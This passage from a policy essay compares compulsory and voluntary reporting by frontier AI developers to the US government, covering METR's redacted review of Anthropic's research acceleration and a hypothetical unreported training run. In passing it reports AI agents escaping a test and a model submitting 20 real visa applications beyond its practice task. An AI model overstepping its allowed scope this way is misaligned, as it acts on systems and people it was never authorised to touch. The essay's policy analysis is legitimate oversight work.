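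The second set of reviews, published on 5 November, covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed staff. METR also learned when models became available to most employees, which outsiders seldom know for a model that never goes on sale. It did not ask to use the unreleased models.

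Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is rough, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The scores of unreleased models made a real difference to the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that hard to believe.

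Readers can check little of this themselves. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

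The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which was the useful information here. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

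The terms have been getting better. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Anthropic has kept the right to remove confidential information, and it could turn down individual requests during the autumn assessment.

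### Are voluntary reports enough?

In some ways these disclosures go beyond what Biden's order required. Section 4.2 did not require companies to report how much AI was speeding up their research or when staff began using a model, though BIS could have added such questions under its proposed rule. The section also did not clearly require them to report that their agents had escaped from a test. Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered information on some of these subjects, probably in more depth than a form would have produced.

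But the developers also chose who would see what they disclosed. METR is a private organisation, and federal officials can read only the redacted version unless Anthropic has shown them more. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a decent one for withholding the evidence from competitors, but it hardly justifies withholding it from a government that can keep it confidential.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued in August that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployment. The Hugging Face case supports this, especially since the earlier warnings took five weeks to come out. Mandatory reporting would have helped less with Anthropic's January case, which the company had missed, but a power to investigate might have helped.

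Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a more favourable view of what companies do unprompted. In a reply to critics, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a frontier developer can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, which he calls a "race to the top". He lists costly steps Anthropic has taken, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to Mythos and extensive published reports. His argument has some support, since four competing developers let METR examine how they use agents internally, though no American law required it.

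Yet most of Amodei's list concerns good conduct rather than disclosure, and its first item is Anthropic's support for SB 53, which makes some disclosure compulsory. He also accepts that the company handled some things badly, including a letter to Congress that blamed the hacking incidents on a misconfiguration rather than on the model's goals. Anthropic later walked back that explanation, but Congress had been relying on the company's interpretation of its own accident.

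Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise. That is a fair point about voluntary access, because a company that expects to lose control of its secrets may stop inviting reviewers. What the government should see is a separate question, and Mowshowitz also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

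## What is lost without legal compulsion?

A subpoena for Anthropic's redacted material would get Congress one company's evidence on one subject. Biden's reporting duty applied to every company above the computing thresholds, and BIS's proposed rule would have repeated the questions each quarter. This is how that system compares with what federal officials get now:

| Information | Old duty or proposed rule | Now | Gap or gain |
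|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Current and planned training; under the rule, a quarterly notice covering the next six months | Whatever companies volunteer | Clear gap |
| Computing clusters | Existence, location and total computing power | Hints from electricity data, spending and, for clusters abroad, export licences | Clear gap |
| Possession and security of weights | Who owns and holds them, and how they protect them | General descriptions in published safety frameworks; perhaps more under some contracts | Gap, widest on who holds the weights |
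| Red-team results | The company's own results and its fixes | Published system cards, plus CAISI's tests of the models companies offer | Better tests, fewer companies |
| Ability of unreleased models | Only what the company's own tests showed | CAISI's tests, and up to 30 days' access under the voluntary framework | Gain where companies take part |
| Internal deployment | No express requirement, but BIS could have asked | No federal report; California gets confidential summaries | Loss of the right to ask |
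| Incidents | No express requirement, but BIS could have asked | A White House demand for immediate reports, with no stated penalty | Probably a gain |

CAISI's tests can't fill the gaps in the first three rows.

### The White House's demand for incident reports

In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

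On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Their statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute, does not define "incident" and names no penalty. Days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a reporting process for companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has a 120-day deadline, which should fall in February 2027. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

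A company that hides an incident would therefore defy the White House without clearly breaking a federal law. After the Fable 5 shutdown, few developers would want to be in that position. But officials can punish a company for silence only if they learn of the incident some other way.

A legal duty to report incidents would also need to define them well. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether the company also notified any US agency. California officials said the break-in fell below their state's threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), published by Lawfare, concluded that the break-in was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

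Ten days before the task force's statement, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord on safety controls. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that the companies already followed several of the practices. The accord should still produce reports on models in training, earlier than CAISI usually sees them. But those reports go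 to the company's own board, and neither account of the accord mentions giving the government a copy. If a president revived the reporting duty, these reports would be an obvious thing to request.

### Developers who have signed nothing

BIS's proposal in the Federal Register would have covered anyone located in the United States and any company organised under American law, including foreign branches, universities and research centres. It would have applied whether or not a developer had signed an agreement or wanted the White House's goodwill. It would not have reached a Chinese company training in China, so neither mandatory reporting nor voluntary testing gives the government much information about DeepSeek's plans.

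The Congressional Research Service identifies one potential gap in the June order: developers may decline to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects some informal pressure on companies that don't take part, particularly once their competitors have joined. That pressure probably works best on companies that officials already know about and that want to sell something. It should have little effect on a little-known start-up that trains models for its own use.

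Legal compulsion alone doesn't reveal such companies. BIS sent its 2024 survey to developers it had already identified, and one that ignored the proposed rule might have gone unnoticed for a while. The cluster requirement would have helped, because a cloud provider had to report a large cluster even if it trained nothing. BIS could then have asked who was renting the machines, though a developer with its own cluster would have been harder to find.

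### Early notice and follow-up questions

The table shows that the government now learns about models later, but the delay matters more for some purposes than others. Before a run starts, officials can offer help against foreign spies or warn the company that it is a target. They can also prepare. CAISI has a small staff, so it would help to know in spring if three companies expected to finish large models in November. BIS also wanted to know early whether the government should encourage someone to build models for the defense industry.

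A month before release, officials can still test a model and ask for changes to its safeguards. But by then the company may have used it internally for some time, during which thieves could have stolen the weights.

The proposed rule would also have put the same questions to every company it covered. BIS would have decided the form of the answers, so it could have compared how two companies protected their model weights, or added up the computing power that the industry planned to use. Identical forms would not have made it easier to compare models' abilities, because companies run different tests under different conditions. CAISI's own tests are better for that purpose, at least for the models it gets. Less is known about comparisons under the voluntary framework, because the White House official who announced the tests gave Rozen no details of the metrics or of how the government would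 report results.

If a company's answer was vague, BIS could have required the company to clarify it within seven days. CAISI can ask the same follow-up question, but the company may decline to answer, and CAISI could lose access to the next model if it presses too hard.

The quarterly schedule would also have required each company, after its first report, to tell BIS about any changes or confirm that there were none. Without that requirement, when a company stops volunteering information today, officials can't tell whether it has stopped training large models or just stopped talking about them.

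The old system was not very stable, however. The order behind it lasted less than 15 months. A final rule might have survived a little longer, since BIS would presumably have had to take public comments before repealing it, but BIS could have immediately stopped asking difficult questions.

### Lying and keeping quiet

A company commits a crime if it wilfully refuses a demand under section 705 of the DPA, but not if it refuses a request from CAISI. Federal law does make it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction, and this covers voluntary answers to CAISI. The maximum sentence for a false statement is usually five years, compared with one year for refusing to answer BIS.

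Leaving out a fact is usually safer than misstating it. The same law forbids concealing a material fact by "trick, scheme, or device", but courts have generally required a separate duty to disclose it. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a former official who had omitted relevant facts when he asked for ethics advice, because nothing had required him to disclose them.

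A developer can therefore give CAISI one model, describe it accurately, and not mention a stronger one. If a tester asks directly whether a stronger model exists, the developer can decline to answer but is not allowed to deny it. Specific questions are useful even without legal compulsion because a refusal is informative, but officials have to know enough to ask them.

### An unreported training run

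Suppose an American start-up with no testing agreement, plenty of investors' money and less than $500 million in revenue decides in March to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It wants the model for its own research and has no plans to release it. It buys 120,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of the theoretical maximum out of them. The run will take:

3 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1.2 × 10^20) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

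The cluster is ready in July. Training starts on 1 September and ends around 12 November, and staff begin using the model in December.

| Date | The company | Under the 2024 proposal | Under present arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Has approved the plan and ordered the chips | Reports the cluster and the run, 139 days before training starts; must answer BIS's questions within 30 days of getting them | Reports nothing |
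| 15 July | Has a working cluster | Sends a second notice; BIS can ask how the company will protect the run and get answers before it starts | Reports nothing |
| 15 October | Is about 60% of the way through training | Sends a third notice; its answers arrive around the time training ends | Reports nothing |
| 15 January | Has used the model for over a month | Reports the finished run, or confirms that it plans no more (the draft is unclear) | Reports nothing unless there has been an incident |

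Officials might hear about the project today from a chip seller, an electricity company or an employee. The June order also lets the company ask the government during development whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. But the company has little reason to ask, because the review period comes before a release and it has none planned. If its revenue were above $500 million, it would have to send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state apparently can't share those with the federal government.

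Under mandatory reporting, BIS could have told CAISI that this model existed, though it could not have stopped the run. CAISI could then have asked to test the model. Without those reports, CAISI would now have to guess which company to contact.

The example also shows some weak points in the proposal. If the company had approved the run on 16 April, the first notice would have come on 15 July, 48 days before training. A company that already had its cluster could have approved and started the run on 16 July and finished in late September, between two notices. BIS says in its introduction to the rule that reports would cover activities in the past quarter as well as planned ones, but the draft regulation requires companies to identify activities planned for the next six months. BIS would probably have corrected this discrepancy in a final rule.

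The same wording is a problem in January. If only planned training counted, the company could have confirmed that it had nothing to report just as its staff were starting to rely on the model. BIS could have sent a full set of questions only after a notice of activity, though it could still have asked the company to clarify its November answers or sent a separate survey under section 705. Even the proposed rule would have been hard to apply to a company that trained one powerful model and then used it quietly for two years.

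### Objections to compulsory reporting

The government never had the quarterly system, because BIS never finished the rule. The notices, deadlines and confirmations in the example were only planned, and nobody knows whether BIS would have asked good questions or how well it would have read the answers. The government did have a presidential order to collect the information and one completed survey, which showed that companies would answer such questions and that BIS could get the answers within months of being told to. Losing the order was a real loss, but it is fairer to call the quarterly system a missed opportunity.

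A threshold based on training compute also catches the wrong companies more often as methods change. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using compute thresholds to trigger reports, and that objection is now stronger. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after the main training run, and from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. The proposed definition of training included reinforcement learning, but much of the compute in that stage is used to generate attempts for the model to learn from, and the draft doesn't make clear whether that compute counts.

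Computation at the time of use would not count toward the threshold. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each one. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the computation for an answer rises from 4 × 10^14 operations to 4 × 10^16. The answer may be much better, but the training total stays the same. A developer could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which would keep most of the large model's ability while staying below the threshold.

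This objection applies to any fixed threshold, but it is weaker against reporting itself, because the threshold only determines which companies BIS can question. Once a company had passed it, BIS could have asked about reinforcement learning, reasoning time or anything else relevant to safety. Commerce was also supposed to update the thresholds regularly. A trigger based on a company's total spending on AI development might work better now, since companies would find it harder to avoid by moving computation from one stage to another. The June order's test of hacking ability avoids the problem, but only for models that developers provide.

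Direct testing is the best argument for the present arrangements. A company that reports no dangerous results may have run poor tests, and the government can't tell that from a form. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the benchmark in the June order a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. That seems right for hacking ability. But the center also describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a workable mandatory system, which hardly supports leaving participation to developers. The government also didn't have to choose between testing and compulsory reports, since it had a basis for both in late 2024. Testers could have used the reports to decide which models to ask for.

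Companies may also be more candid when nobody compels them. Lawyers handle legal demands and tend to answer only the question asked, whereas METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff allowed for fuller answers. This is a serious objection to compulsion on uncertain and embarrassing subjects, such as near misses or doubts about a model's motives. It hardly applies to the planned size of a training run or the location of a cluster, because a company can state those facts in a line without any special trust in the reader.

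Voluntary sharing carries legal risks that can make companies less candid. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. Ropes & Gray warns that litigants could subpoena information about software flaws that companies share with the government's clearinghouse. Section 705, by contrast, gives compelled answers statutory confidentiality. The administration seems to recognise the problem. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the AI software company Emergent. Congress could give compulsory reports the same protection.

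Aviation has long combined mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines and other operators must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately, while pilots can send confidential reports of lesser problems to a system run by NASA. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could similarly be required to report a short list of facts and allowed to report the rest through a protected channel.

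The remaining worry is that hackers could steal what the government collects. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, some of its most sensitive files. A collection of reports on how every frontier developer protects its model weights would attract the same kind of attacker, and BIS's plan to take notices by email was a further reason for concern. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the June order, because federal systems may now hold sensitive details of models and cyber threats. The risk therefore exists whether government access is compulsory or voluntary.

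The risk of theft does limit what a sensible government would ask for. Thieves would gain little from the date and size of a planned training run, but a full description of a company's defences could help them break in. BIS could have asked whether an independent team had recently tried to steal the weights and whether it had succeeded. Section 705 allows inspections, so BIS could have sent inspectors to read the details on the company's premises instead of collecting the most sensitive papers.
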